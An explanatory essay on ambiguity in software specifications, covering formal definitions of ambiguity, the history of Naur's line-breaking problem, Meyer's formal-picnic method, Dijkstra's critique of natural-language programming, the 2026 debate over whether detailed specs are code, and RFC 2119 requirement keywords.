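# Ambiguity in software specifications: why plain English leaves room for several programs, and how formal languages, types and tests narrow it

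## What a specification is and when it is ambiguous

A software specification is a statement of what a program must do. It can be one sentence in an email or a document of several hundred pages, and people mostly write it in everyday language. Berry, Kamsties and Krieger (2003), in *From Contract Drafting to Software Specification*, cite a survey of businesses in which 71.8% of the documents available for working out requirements were in common natural language and 5.3% in formalized language. A programmer, or these days often an AI model, turns the specification into code. Because a computer follows code to the letter, every loose phrase has to become a definite instruction. If a phrase could mean two things, whoever writes the code chooses between them and may not notice doing so.

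### A specification as a set of programs

Many different programs can satisfy one specification. MIT's *Designing Specifications* (2015), a reading for a programming course, treats every possible program as a point in a space and a specification as the region containing the acceptable programs. Its main example is a search that takes a list and a value and returns a position where the value occurs. Given the list [7, 3, 7] and the value 7, a program that searches from the front returns the first position, one that searches from the back returns the third, and both are acceptable. If the specification requires the earliest position instead, the region shrinks and no longer includes the program that searches from the back.

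A statement in English often fails to mark out a single region. To program it at all, someone has to settle on a reading, meaning one plausible interpretation that is precise enough to code, and each reading has its own set of acceptable programs. A specification is ambiguous if it has at least two readings that give different results on some input. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, put this in symbols while building Orchid, a collection of programming tasks with deliberately ambiguous requirements. (A requirement is a single statement within a specification.) Write $\mathbb{I}(R)$ for the set of plausible readings of a requirement $R$, and $F_I(x)$ for the output that reading $I$ calls for on input $x$. Then $R$ is ambiguous exactly when

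$$\exists\, I, I' \in \mathbb{I}(R)\ \ \exists x:\quad F_I(x) \neq F_{I'}(x).$$

In one example, a requester asks for a program that removes duplicate occurrences from a list of whole numbers and keeps the rest in order. Given [1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5], a program that removes every number that occurs more than once returns [1, 3, 5], while a program that keeps only the first copy of each number returns [1, 2, 3, 4, 5]. Both programs return [1, 2, 3] unchanged because it has no repeats, so a requester who tried only that list would see nothing wrong with either.

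Under this definition, a requirement is not ambiguous if two people picture the job differently but no input makes their programs produce different outputs. The definition does not settle which readings count as plausible, and no formula can. A recommended practice from the engineering association IEEE says each requirement should have exactly one interpretation. Berry and colleagues object that no specification could meet this standard, since somebody will always understand it differently from somebody else. They discuss a rougher test, due to the requirements researcher Davis, in which ten people each say what a sentence means, and the sentence is probably ambiguous if their answers differ. Even if all ten agree, the sentence may still be ambiguous, because an eleventh person might read it differently.

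Whether a requirement is ambiguous depends partly on who is reading it, and readers' judgements vary a good deal. In *Identifying and Classifying Ambiguity for Regulatory Requirements*, Massey, Rutledge and colleagues gave 17 participants in a graduate course 50 minutes to look for ambiguities in 104 lines of a US regulation on health-record software. The participants found 33 each on average, but they did not agree strongly on how many there were or of what type. In *Towards Better Requirements from the Crowd* (2025), two annotators labelled 50 feature requests from open-source projects. Their agreement on ambiguity was 0.61 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

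### Vagueness, silence, contradiction and freedom

People also use the word "ambiguous" for three other faults, and for one thing that is no fault at all.

A vague requirement has borderline cases. "The page must load fast" is vague because nobody can say exactly which load times count as fast. In *Ambiguity in Requirements Engineering*, Gervasi, Ferrari and colleagues distinguish an ambiguous statement, which has several separate meanings that are each clear, from a vague one, which covers a continuous range. People usually fix vagueness by specifying a number, although Berry and colleagues point out that an arbitrary number may not capture what the client wanted.

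An underspecified requirement leaves out something that affects the program's behaviour and that the requester cares about. *Probing the Unknown* (Denny, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a request to find the smallest even value in a list. No word in the request has a double meaning, but it doesn't specify what the program should do if every number is odd. Such an omission usually makes the request ambiguous in the exact sense too, because several plausible programs will fill the gap differently, and *GuardRails* (Pawagi and Kumar, 2023) defines ambiguity to include it. Its example is a function that returns the first non-zero value in a list. On an empty list, the function might return zero or stop with an error. Even a programmer who thinks of the empty list may overlook a list whose only entry is NaN, a "not a number" value that computers treat as different from zero. To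 repair an omission, the requester has to supply the missing rule, whereas a double meaning requires a choice between the meanings.

If a specification contradicts itself, the set of acceptable programs is empty. Suppose one line requires a reminder to be sent to every late-paying customer each morning, and another forbids more than one reminder a month. Once a customer has been late for two mornings, no program can obey both lines.

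A request for any position of the value 7 leaves the programmer a choice on purpose. For [7, 3, 7], every reader agrees that the first and third positions are the acceptable outputs, and the requester is content with either. This is good practice because the programmer can then pick whichever method is faster or simpler.

A requirement's wording alone may not show whether it deliberately leaves the programmer a choice or is ambiguous. Gervasi and colleagues discuss a requirement to "delete the user and send the notification within a month". If the writer wants only some fixed limit of about a month, a programmer can add thirty days to today's date. A programmer who misses that freedom may build a full calendar with leap years, which is correct but needlessly complicated. However, a writer who meant calendar months and never noticed that "month" could mean anything else would have typed the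 same words, so only the writer can say which was meant.

### Where the second reading comes from

Linguists classify ambiguities by their source. A lexical ambiguity comes from a single word with more than one meaning. The textbook example is "bank", which can mean a river's edge or a lender, but unrelated meanings like these seldom confuse anyone for long. Kamsties, Berry and Paech (2001) find in *Detecting Ambiguities in Requirements Documents Using Inspections* that words with several related meanings cause far more trouble. In a requirement that pressing two buttons turns the alarm off, "alarm" may refer to the noise now sounding or to the device's general ability to raise alarms. If the device is built to the second reading, a user who only wanted to stop the noise could disable all future alarms.

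A sentence is syntactically ambiguous when its words can be grouped in more than one way, as in "The product shall show the weather for the next 24 hours". If "for the next 24 hours" belongs to "weather", the product displays a forecast. If it belongs to "show", the product displays the current weather and keeps doing so for a day. English prose has no brackets to mark which grouping is meant.

A sentence is semantically ambiguous when its words and grammar are clear but it still has two meanings. "All sections have a hallway" can describe one hallway that every section shares, or a separate hallway for each. Scholars disagree on where this category begins. Gervasi and colleagues would call the hallway example syntactic because brackets would resolve it too, and Yang and colleagues classify missing details as vagueness. The formal definition of ambiguity does not depend on these labels, which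 are mainly useful as a list of places to look for it.

Someone who knows the language of a requirement but not its domain will miss a domain-dependent ambiguity. Kamsties and colleagues give the example "Generate a dial tone," which is unambiguous within one country, where a national standard fixes the tone, but ambiguous in an international telephone system, because the national standards conflict. Another of their examples states that the doors of a lift never open at a floor unless the lift is standing there. An engineer may read this as a fact about a mechanical lock, which requires nothing of the software, or as a rule that the software must enforce. If the programmer assumes a lock and the lift has none, the doors can open when the lift is not there.

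A suspicious word is therefore only weak evidence of ambiguity. *A Retrieval-Augmented Framework for Detecting and Resolving Pragmatic Ambiguities in Natural Language* (2026) describes a tool that first flags terms in sentences such as "The system shall generate regular reports for users." The tool then confirms an ambiguity only if different domain knowledge leads to different interpretations.

Kamsties and colleagues report 4 linguistic ambiguities and 54 domain-dependent ones in a single requirements document. A reviewer who knew English perfectly but nothing about the field would have caught about 7% of them. The ratio may differ in other documents, and the count covers only the ambiguities that somebody found, sorted into categories that overlap.

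Kamsties and colleagues add that most ambiguities in the documents they had investigated were domain-dependent. To explain this, they cite psycholinguistic experiments indicating that people often settle on one preferred reading of a sentence once they consider its meaning and context. Context leads readers to one reading of the weather forecast, but it helps much less if they have never heard of conflicting dial tones.

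### Unconscious disambiguation

A reader asked for the first vowel in "pear" is likely to answer e without pausing. In the course that Denny and colleagues studied, the expected answer was a, because the imaginary client meant the first in alphabetical order. Berry and colleagues call it unconscious disambiguation when a reader takes the first meaning that comes to mind as the only one, without noticing the others.

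Asking readers whether a specification is ambiguous exposes little ambiguity, because a reader who has found only one interpretation will honestly answer no. According to *Semantic Ambiguity and Perceived Ambiguity*, a listener perceives an utterance as ambiguous only if processing it yields distinct interpretations.

In *TAPHSIR*, Ezzini, Arora and colleagues (2022) measured this effect for pronouns. Two annotators with half a day's training went through 22 industrial specifications, from fields such as medicine, railways and aerospace, and marked what each pronoun referred to. Of 737 pronouns, 342 counted as ambiguous, either because an annotator could not decide or because the two gave different answers. In about 87% of the ambiguous cases, both annotators thought the pronoun was clear but understood it differently. Some of these disagreements may have been slips, and an engineer on the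 project might have known the right answer, so the figure could overstate the problem for a working team. Even so, only asking the annotators whether each pronoun was clear would have missed roughly 300 disagreements that comparing their answers revealed.

Telling reviewers what to look for helps somewhat. Kamsties and colleagues ran controlled experiments with students at two German universities. Teams of three, spending 4.5 hours in total, found 18% of the ambiguities with a general technique and 25% with one tailored to the field. Students who translated the document into a formal specification language noticed 9%, but they interpreted 72% of the ambiguities correctly, which partly explains how projects survive documents full of them. Gervasi and colleagues note that the programmer, the tester and the manual writer must all guess the intended meaning, and the chance of that falls with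 each additional reader.

Even people who know that something is missing have difficulty finding it. Pawagi and Kumar (2024), in *Probeable Problems for Beginner-level Programming-with-AI Contests*, gave 26 student teams five programming problems with details left out. They warned the teams about the omissions and let them query an automated "client" about any input. The average team handled 3.88 of the 19 missing details. The teams noticed more than this number shows, because they also had to work out some odd rules from examples and had only 90 minutes.

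Denny and colleagues used the same format in a first-year course with about a thousand students. More than half of the students who later failed the course asked the client no questions before coding. Among the top students, 5.1% asked none on the first such problem and 2.4% asked none on the third. This comparison does not show that asking questions causes good grades. Students at every level asked more questions as they got used to the format.

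The method that Kamsties and colleagues rate as most effective for finding ambiguities is to have several people each write down what a requirement means, then compare their answers. It doesn't rely on any of them noticing the ambiguity. Because it takes so much work, the researchers consider it practical only for small sets of requirements.

Software can now make a version of this comparison. In *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026), a program translated each of 64 requirements for a haemodialysis machine into logic five times, and a solver checked whether the translations were equivalent. For twelve requirements, they were not all equivalent. One cause was a pair of rules for flow rates of "0 to 200" and "200 to 400" millilitres per minute, which left it unclear which rule applied at exactly 200. After a round of rewriting, all the translations of each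 requirement were equivalent. This is good evidence that the text had become more definite, but not that it matched what the clinicians wanted.

Comparing readers' interpretations of a requirement doesn't reveal an ambiguity if all the readers miss the same meaning. Berry and colleagues, who had written a handbook on ambiguity, admit that they saw only one meaning in a requirement about a tank's water level, although the requirement had at least four. For finding ambiguity, readers from different trades are more useful than a larger number of readers from one trade.

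### One request and its twelve readings

A manager might send a programmer this request:

> Every morning at nine, email customers who have an overdue invoice, but do not email anyone twice.

It is short, grammatical and easy to follow, and it leaves at least three questions open.

In a specification, "nine o'clock" is ambiguous without a time zone. If the company is in Madrid and a customer is in New York, nine in the morning at the office is usually three in the morning for the customer. The program could use the company's local time or each customer's.

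The word "overdue" is ambiguous unless the specification gives the time at which it applies. Suppose the company copies its invoice records every night and runs its mailings from the copy. If a customer pays at half past eight, a program that reads the copy will still send a reminder at nine, but a program that reads the live records will not.

"Twice" can be read in at least three ways. Suppose a customer has one invoice that falls overdue on Monday and another that falls overdue on Wednesday, and pays neither that week. If the rule is at most one email per day, the customer receives five emails from Monday to Friday. If it is one email per invoice, the customer receives two, on Monday and Wednesday. If it is one email ever, the customer receives one on Monday and none after that.

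The three choices are independent, so the request has 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 readings, and any two of them lead to programs that would treat some customer differently. There are at least twelve readings because the manager also has not said what to do if an email fails to arrive.

Some of these questions are harder to spot than others. A careful reader of English could see the problem with "twice". The problem with "nine" exists only if the customers live in more than one time zone, just as the dial tone is ambiguous only across borders. Only someone who knows about the nightly copy can see the problem with "overdue", so a programmer who doesn't know about it would count six readings.

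## Whether English can be made precise enough

The obvious way to fix an ambiguous request is to rewrite it more carefully. Computer scientists have argued for half a century about how well this works, and much of the argument goes back to one small task, breaking a text into lines. Between 1969 and 1985, several authors described this task in English, each trying to correct the previous description.

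### The line-breaking problem

In 1969 the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur set a text-formatting task in about sixty words, which *The Formal Picnic approach to requirements* (Meyer, 2018) reprints. The input is a text with blanks or new-line characters between its words. The program must lay the text out in lines, breaking them only where the input has a blank or a new-line character. It must fill each line "as far as possible" without exceeding MAXPOS, a fixed maximum number of characters. If the limit is 10, "Who What When" won't fit on one line, because it has 13 characters including the two blanks.

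Naur also published a program for the task and a proof that it was correct. Such a proof is a mathematical argument that a program meets its description on every possible input, whereas a test covers only the inputs somebody tries. Some computer scientists of the time thought proof was the only respectable way to check a program. In 1975 John Goodenough and Susan Gerhart, defending testing, examined published programs that had proofs and found significant errors in many of them. Meyer (1985) reports in *On formalism in specifications* that Naur's program had seven errors, some minor and some serious.

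*Development of a Methodology for Classifying Software Errors* (Gerhart, 1976) includes a paper, written with Lawrence Yelowitz, that describes several of the program's faults. The program had no explicit provision for stopping. It could print stray blanks and line breaks at the start, and it mixed up two symbols for the new-line character. It also held each word in a temporary store until a blank or new-line character arrived, so if the input ended right after "When", it never printed that word.

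The program still left out the last word after a second proof. Ralph London corrected one error in the program and proved several properties of the corrected version, including that every word it printed was in the right place. As Gerhart and Yelowitz point out, London didn't prove that the program printed every word. A proof shows that a program meets a statement of what it should do, and nobody had written down that this program should print every word.

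Gerhart and Yelowitz blame the failures on Naur's description. This is only partly convincing for the lost word, since no reader of Naur's rules would think the program was allowed to throw a word away. They are plainly right about other points. The description doesn't settle whether two blanks in a row end one word or two, or how the program should recognise the end of the text. It also doesn't require the text to begin with a blank or a new-line character, though one step in Naur's reasoning holds only if it does. If the text contains a word longer than MAXPOS, no output obeys the rules.

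### A longer description and its faults

Goodenough and Gerhart wrote a replacement about four times as long, which went through several revisions. They defined a word as a "nonempty sequence of nonbreak characters", where a break is a blank or a new-line character. The input ends with an end-of-text character, ET. The program reduces several breaks in a row to one. If it reaches a word that is too long, it stops and sets a variable called Alarm to TRUE. These rules settle all the questions above about double blanks, endings and long words. Meyer thought that if anyone had ever written an English specification with care, Goodenough and Gerhart had.

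Meyer lists seven common faults, which he calls the sins of the specifier, and he found six of them in the specification. Notkin's lecture notes for a software engineering course, *CSE503* (1999), print the specification in full and match Meyer's sins to its phrases.

"Ambiguity" is the sin that most clearly leads to two different programs. The rules for the output apply "up to the point of error", which could mean the end of the last acceptable word or the character that makes the next word too long. If the limit is 10 characters and the text is "Hello incomprehensible world", one programmer's version might print only "Hello", while another's prints "Hello" and then "incomprehe" on the next line.

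Meyer calls an omission "silence". Goodenough and Gerhart specify that Alarm is TRUE when a word is too long but never give its value when every word fits. Taken literally, their specification allows a program that raises the alarm on every text. They also never properly define a line. Their closest attempt is a parenthesis, "between successive NL characters", which Notkin notes leaves it unclear whether the new-line characters belong to the line.

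Meyer's example of "contradiction" is weaker. The specification describes the input first as a stream of characters and later as a sequence of words, which are mathematically different kinds of object. But it says only that the input "can be viewed as" a sequence of words, as a reader of Adrian Colyer's summary of Meyer's paper objected. Notkin gives a better example, though few programmers would be misled by either. The output should be the same sequence of words as the input, yet it contains line breaks.

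"Overspecification" means describing part of a solution instead of the problem. The specification includes the ET character because Naur worked in Algol 60, a programming language that could not detect the end of its input. The output has no ET, so it cannot be used as input to the same program. Likewise, requiring a variable called Alarm rules out languages that report errors by other means.

The remaining faults mostly slow the reader down. "Noise" is text that adds no information, such as a sentence beginning "Thus, the input can be viewed" that repeats earlier definitions. Changing the wording for no reason is also noise. A word is defined as a "nonempty" sequence and a break as a sequence of "one or more" characters, and a careful reader may stop to ask what the difference is. Meyer calls a restriction that arrives late "remorse". For example, the phrase "if any" is added when the beginning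 of the output text is mentioned, although the earlier text reads as though there will always be some output. The "forward references" are uses of ET and "line" before any definition.

Meyer's seventh sin, "wishful thinking", doesn't occur in the text. It means specifying a feature that nobody could realistically check for, such as that every user will enjoy the program.

Goodenough and Gerhart's additions closed the larger gaps in Naur's text. Their version specifies what to do about a double blank, for example, which a programmer working from Naur's has to guess. The additions also opened smaller gaps, because each new term needed its own definition. Still, Meyer is too harsh when he concludes that adding more English to remove ambiguity only makes matters worse. He later adds that in industry the habit produces documents of thousands of pages that nobody consults. Goodenough and Gerhart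 were not satisfied either, and decided, according to Gerhart and Yelowitz, that nobody could state the full problem in English without some ambiguity or excessive length.

### A detour through mathematics

Meyer's remedy is to translate the English into mathematics and then back into English. He later named this the "formal picnic", after geology students' field trips. Only the delicate parts of a system need this treatment.

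Mathematics helps partly because it encourages people to prove things about a specification. Anyone who writes Naur's rules as formulas will eventually try to prove that every input has an acceptable output. The proof fails for words longer than MAXPOS, so the author has to decide what should happen to them before a programmer encounters one.

Meyer derived his second English text almost mechanically from his formulas. The output may differ from the input only in having a single break character wherever the input has one or more. Any MAXPOS + 1 consecutive characters in the output must include a new-line character, and the number of new-line characters must be as small as possible. If the input has more than MAXPOS nonbreak characters in a row, the program handles the text up to and including the MAXPOS-th of them, then reports an error. With MAXPOS set to 10, the output for "Hello incomprehensible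 world" must therefore end with "incomprehe".

The rule about line length shows where the gain comes from. If the output has $n$ characters $s_1, \dots, s_n$ and $M$ is the limit, then in symbols the rule is

$$\forall i \in \{1,\dots,n-M\}\ \ \exists j \in \{i,\dots,i+M\}:\quad s_j = \text{NL}.$$

In English, the formula means that any $M+1$ consecutive characters include a new-line character. Neither the formula nor this translation refers to a line, so nobody has to define what a line is.

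The result is twice as long as Naur's description and half as long as Goodenough and Gerhart's. Meyer admits that it may "sound funny" to people who don't work with formulas. It is still good evidence that English can be precise without being very long, at least for a problem this small.

The new text also allows more than one output, but it does so more clearly than the old one. With a line limit of 10 characters, a program can print "Who What" and then "When", or "Who" and then "What When". Goodenough and Gerhart asked for as many words as possible on each line. Notkin considers both outputs legitimate under that rule but can't tell whether Goodenough and Gerhart meant to allow both. Under Meyer's rule both are clearly acceptable, because each has one new-line character and no output can have fewer. A requester who wants the first line filled first has to add that requirement.

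Even a perfectly precise text may describe something the requester doesn't want. Suppose somebody runs Meyer's program on a letter with an empty line between paragraphs. The program must reduce the new-line characters between two paragraphs to one break character, and it may use a new line only where it needs one to stay within the limit, so all the paragraphs run together. The text clearly requires this result, but anyone formatting letters will be unhappy with it.

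The same detour works on the reminder emails from the previous section, in which a manager asked a programmer not to "email anyone twice". To turn this into a formula, the programmer has to write that some number is at most 1, and so must decide what to count. Let $e(c,d)$ be the number of emails that customer $c$ gets on day $d$, let $e(c)$ be the number that the customer ever gets, and let $e(i)$ be the number about invoice $i$. The three readings of "twice" become

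$$e(c,d) \le 1, \qquad e(c) \le 1, \qquad e(i) \le 1,$$

for every customer, day and invoice. English allows the manager to write "twice" without choosing among them, but the formula is unfinished until somebody fills in the brackets. If the manager picks the last one, the return trip gives "The program shall send at most one email about any one invoice." That is no harder to read than the original, and it prompts another question, namely whether a customer with two newly overdue invoices should get two emails or one that lists both.

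A program that never sends any email obeys all three formulas. Gerhart and Yelowitz recommend looking for such programs with their "absurd program test", in which the person writing a formal specification tries to find the shortest program that satisfies it, without thinking about the intended solution. If that program is plainly not what anyone wanted, the specification is missing something.

They had plenty of examples from published work. One formal specification was for a program that sets a variable J to 0 if a number is prime and to 1 if it isn't. The formulas stated only what must be true if J is 0 and what must be true if J is 1, so a program that always sets J to 2 satisfies them because neither condition applies. Gerhart had made a similar mistake herself when specifying a magic square, a grid of numbers whose rows, columns and diagonals all have the same sum. She forgot to require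 that the grid contain each whole number from 1 up to the number of cells. A professor reportedly set an exercise with the same omission and was furious when a student met the specification with a program that fills the grid with zeros.

These mistakes happened in the step from an idea to a formula. Gerhart and Yelowitz argue that this step must remain informal, because a proof can't start from an idea in somebody's head. A formal text therefore needs prose beside it that explains its purpose and gives people something to check the formulas against. Nobody could tell from the formula $[J = 1 \Rightarrow \dots]$ alone that J = 2 was a mistake.

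Meyer's advice was to keep the prose short and leave the details to the formal text. Another reader of Colyer's summary objected that many people given both will ignore the mathematics and work from the English, and that the two may come to differ. This is a serious objection for any project where most of the staff can't read the formulas. Deriving the English from the mathematics reduces the risk at the start, but somebody has to make the two agree again whenever either changes.

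Notkin (2007) describes the choice of notation as a trade-off between two risks. When a specification language is closer to the users' own, programmers are less likely to build the wrong system, because users can object in time. But programmers are then more likely to implement the system incorrectly, because they must do more of the translation into code. With a notation closer to the program, the first risk rises and the second falls.

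### Dijkstra's argument against programming in English

Meyer wanted to end up with English, but Edsger Dijkstra, a Dutch computer scientist and one of the founders of the theory of programming, thought that instructing machines in it was a mistake from the start. He argued this in a short essay from the late 1970s, *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*. Some people hoped that machines able to take instructions in everyday language would do more of the work themselves. Dijkstra agreed that such machines would have to be much more complicated, but he denied, for three reasons, that they would make life simpler for their users.

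He begins by pointing out that an interface, here the language in which a person instructs a machine, divides work between the two sides and also adds the work of communicating across it. Changing the interface can therefore easily create more work for both.

The reminder emails show how this happens. The manager's 17-word request takes a minute to write. The programmer then asks about time zones and the nightly copy of the invoices, or, if the programmer doesn't ask, someone spends an afternoon finding out why a customer in New York got an email at three in the morning. Writing the request in a formal notation would have required answering some of those questions at the outset. However, a manager who would have been happy with any of the twelve readings does save time by using English. Dijkstra wrote that the work "can easily increase", which is true but not enough to support a conclusion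 about programming in general.

Another of Dijkstra's reasons is that formal texts rule out nonsense, because a formula or a program has to obey a few simple rules and violations are easy to detect. In his view, the naturalness people see in their native language is the ease of making statements "the nonsense of which is not obvious".

Formal rules do catch a large class of mistakes. Goodenough and Gerhart could use the word "line" without defining it and hardly anyone would notice, but in most programming languages using an undefined name produces an error message. But the rules apply only to the form of a text, so a program can follow them all and still not be what its author wanted, as the program that sets J to 2 does. Dijkstra recognizes this when he describes the computer behind a programming language as a faithful slave, fully capable of carrying out nonsensical instructions.

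Dijkstra also appeals to the history of mathematics. He writes that Greek mathematics got stuck because it remained verbal and pictorial, and that algebra in the Islamic world died when mathematicians, after a timid use of symbols, returned to writing everything out in words. He credits later progress to Europeans such as Vieta, Descartes and Leibniz, who designed good notations that now let schoolchildren do what once took a genius.

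He covers this history in a single sentence and gives no evidence that notation, rather than something else, made the difference. He also doesn't distinguish between using symbols to make a statement exact and using them to make it easier to work with. The ninth-century mathematician al-Khwarizmi posed the problem of a square and ten of its roots that together make thirty-nine. A modern student writes $x^2 + 10x = 39$ and gets the positive answer 3 in a few lines. The verbal version is harder to work with, but it has the same solutions and isn't ambiguous. So the history mainly supports symbols as a tool for calculating and proving, whereas a specification needs exactness, which al-Khwarizmi achieved in words.

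Dijkstra doesn't really answer the objection that everyday language usually works when people give each other instructions, because the person receiving them knows the subject and fills the gaps sensibly. In *Natural language programming*, a study of how people write out procedures, Miller groups programs with kitchen recipes and trouble-shooting manuals. A recipe can tell the cook to fry the onions until they are soft without giving a temperature. On this view, the obstacle in Dijkstra's day was that machines lacked the knowledge to fill such gaps.

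Knowledge fills many gaps, and a good programmer would never have needed Goodenough and Gerhart to define a word. But people who know a subject well also fill gaps without noticing, and they don't all fill them the same way. Notkin quotes a requirement from a real mission-critical project. The sender transmits three copies of a message over three separate channels, and the receiver accepts the message by a two-out-of-three vote. An engineer might assume that the receiver accepts as soon as two identical copies arrive, or that it waits for the third. The project's engineers instead built a receiver that checked the channels in turn with a time limit. If the limit ran out on the third channel after two identical copies had come in, it accepted the message. That may well have been the best solution, but nobody could have predicted it from the requirement, and whoever wrote the sending side might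 have counted on something else.

Dijkstra guessed that if computing had begun with only native languages, people might have needed a few thousand years to develop a usable formal system. He also suspected that machines programmable in Dutch or Swahili would be as hard to build as to use. Such machines now exist as coding agents, AI models that write and run code over many steps and can turn an English sentence into a working program. English has not become more precise. The agents fill in what the sentence leaves out, as a human programmer would, so Dijkstra's doubts about the person using the machine still apply.

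### Whether a detailed specification is already code

Those doubts returned in 2026, after some programmers had begun to recommend writing only a specification and having a coding agent produce all the code. In *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (2026), on the blog Haskell for all, Gabriella Gonzalez argues that this saves much less work than it seems to. She says a document precise enough to generate a working program reliably must become code or something very like it, such as "highly structured and formal English", so the work of being precise remains in a different form. She quotes Dijkstra on interfaces to explain why.

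Her main exhibit is Symphony, an OpenAI project for managing several coding agents at once. OpenAI published it with a long specification and invited readers to have an agent build it in any programming language they liked. Gonzalez shows that much of this specification is barely prose. It contains lists of data fields with their types, stretches of pseudocode (program steps in no particular programming language) and formulas such as the one for how long to wait before retrying a failed task. In milliseconds, the wait after failed attempt number $a$ is

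$$\min\left(10000 \cdot 2^{\,a-1},\ \text{maximum}\right).$$

With the standard maximum of five minutes, the formula gives ten seconds, then twenty, then forty, and five minutes from the sixth attempt onward. An English sentence could state the same rule, but it would be longer, and the programmer would have to turn it back into the formula. The document describes one of its sections as "intentionally redundant", to help a coding agent, though Meyer would have called that redundancy noise.

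Gonzalez followed OpenAI's suggestion and asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to build Symphony in the programming language Haskell. The result had several bugs, which she had to prompt the agent to fix. Even after the error messages stopped, the program made no progress on the simple test task of creating an empty code repository.

The specification was already about a sixth as long as the accompanying implementation in Elixir, another programming language, and Gonzalez thinks that adding more detail would only bring them closer in length. She compares this to Borges's story about an empire whose mapmakers draw a map as large as the empire. But a specification a sixth as long as the code is still a large saving in length, if it is enough to work from. Lengths in different notations are hard to compare, so the figure is weak evidence for either side.

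In March 2026 one agent, working in one language, failed to turn Symphony's specification into a working program without help. This single attempt doesn't establish whether the document was sufficient, because the specification could have a gap or the agent could have made a mistake in implementing something clear. To find out which, somebody would have to give the document to several agents or programmers and compare the results. If most of them went wrong at the same passage, that passage would probably be at fault, while bugs scattered at random would suggest mistakes by the builders. Gonzalez answers people who suggest a more popular language than Haskell by arguing that an agent that struggles with Haskell can't reliably go beyond its training data. If she is right, the failure is evidence about the agent much more than about the specification. A newer model might succeed with the same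 text.

Her other example has the same problem. YAML, a format for configuration files, has an extremely detailed specification and an official set of tests, but the vast majority of programs that read YAML don't fully conform to it. This is good evidence that a detailed specification doesn't guarantee correct programs. But a test can show that a program deviates only if the right answer is definite, so on the points the tests cover, the errors are in the programs.

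In *A sufficiently comprehensive spec is not (necessarily) code*, Hillel Wayne answers the comic strip joke about specifications and code that Gonzalez set out to expand. Like the MIT course reading in the previous section, Wayne treats a specification as a set of acceptable programs. Code is one member of that set, so a specification and code differ whenever the set has more than one member.

A requester who adds detail makes the set smaller. If $P(S)$ is the set of programs that satisfy a specification $S$, then a specification $S_2$ refines $S_1$ when

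$$P(S_2) \subseteq P(S_1),$$

that is, when every program acceptable under $S_2$ was already acceptable under $S_1$. Adding "fill the first line before starting the next" to Meyer's description is a refinement. It excludes programs that print "Who" and then "What When", and it admits no new ones.

Wayne calls a specification sufficient when the requester would be satisfied with any reasonable program that meets it, so refinement can stop while several programs are still possible. His example is a business person who asks for a tool that converts miles to kilometres. An agent could respond with a phone app or a terminal command, and the requester may want neither, so the next version of the request asks for a text box on a website. That still leaves choices open, including whether a mile is 1.6, 1.61 or 1.609 kilometres. For 100 miles, the answers are 160, 161 and 160.9. Someone planning a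 drive will accept any of them and needs no further detail in the specification, but a surveyor would have to refine it further.

Wayne includes the word "reasonable" in this definition to exclude programs such as a converter that also secretly mines cryptocurrency. No finite list of requirements excludes every such program, so a sufficient specification always relies on some good sense in whoever implements it. The definition therefore depends on the same knowledgeable reader as the objection to Dijkstra.

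Wayne and Gonzalez agree on more than the titles of their pieces suggest. Wayne also thinks that programmers will still have to write specifications, because people who don't program seem unable to put their wishes into a formal language. He mentions Cucumber, a tool meant to let business people write formal specifications, as a failed attempt. Gonzalez's claim is about what a text must look like before an agent can be relied on to build from it. She doesn't claim that every specification picks out just one program.

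Meyer's line-breaking text is a useful test of that claim. It is highly structured and formal English, so Gonzalez might count it as code. But it requires the smallest possible number of new-line characters without giving a method for finding it, which a program must include. A programmer still has to invent the steps, and many different sequences would work. Symphony's specification spells out many steps, either because its users care about them or because it is overspecified, which Meyer considers a sin. Calling both documents code hides the difference between specifying a result and specifying the steps to reach it.

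People still disagree about how much detail a requester must write before every reasonable program is good enough. The amount differs between a unit converter and a system that coordinates a team of agents, because it depends on how many points the requester cares about and how many of those the builder will get right without being told. The 17 words about overdue invoices are not enough for a manager who would mind customers getting five reminders in a week. Adding that each invoice gets at most one email would deal with that complaint but leave the time zone unspecified.

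## Keywords, grammar and variables

A manager can write a more exact request than those 17 words without giving up English. Formal languages get their precision from several separate techniques, and writers can use some of them in prose. The easiest is to give a few words fixed meanings.

### Words with one meaning

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) publishes RFCs, the documents that specify how computers on the internet communicate. Companies that never speak to each other write software from the same RFC, so they need to interpret its requirements the same way. *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (Bradner, 1997), known as RFC 2119, defines three levels of obligation. MUST marks an absolute requirement. SHOULD allows exceptions for good reasons, provided the programmer has understood and weighed the consequences. MAY marks something optional, although software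 without the option has to work with software that has it.

MUST rules out every program that does anything else, while MAY allows programs of both kinds. With SHOULD, whether a program that ignores the recommendation conforms depends on why its author ignored it. Two identical programs might differ in conformance because one author weighed the consequences and the other never read the recommendation. Christian Huitema reads SHOULD as "MUST UNLESS", which Carpenter (2025) quotes with approval in *Re: Question about BCP 14 / RFC 8174*. The IETF's steering group, the IESG (2025), therefore advises writers to give the reason for each SHOULD. "The program SHOULD NOT send reminders on Sundays" leaves a programmer guessing about exceptions. If the writer adds "because nobody is in the office to answer replies", a company with Sunday staff knows it can ignore the rule.

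RFC 2119 described its key words only as "often" capitalized, so readers couldn't tell whether a lower-case "must" had the defined meaning. The problem occurs in its own guidance, which says the key words "MUST only be used" where programs need them to work together or to prevent harm, and then that they "must not be used" to impose a particular method. The second phrase could be an absolute prohibition or ordinary advice. RFC 8174, *Ambiguity of Uppercase vs Lowercase in RFC 2119 Key Words* (Leiba, 2017), restricted the special meanings to words in capitals and left lower-case words with their normal English meanings.

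A sentence in an RFC can be binding without a capitalised key word. The IESG's example is "The client sends a CR and LF after a command", which requires those two characters after every command. A programmer who searches only for key words will miss requirements like this.

*Simplified Language for Specifying Interoperability* (Thomson, 2025) proposes keeping MUST and dropping the other RFC 2119 keywords. RFC 2119 makes SHALL an exact synonym of MUST, and 644 recent RFCs contain MUST 17,327 times and SHALL only 810 times, so writers would lose little by dropping SHALL. Thomson also points out that some RFCs contain "MAY NOT", which has no definition. "The program MAY NOT retry" could forbid a second attempt or make it optional. Thomson further argues that if one program may do something, every other program must be able to handle it, so writers should specify that requirement instead of using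 MAY. This argument is weaker, because MAY makes explicit that the writer left a choice open on purpose, which is often unclear from the wording of a requirement.

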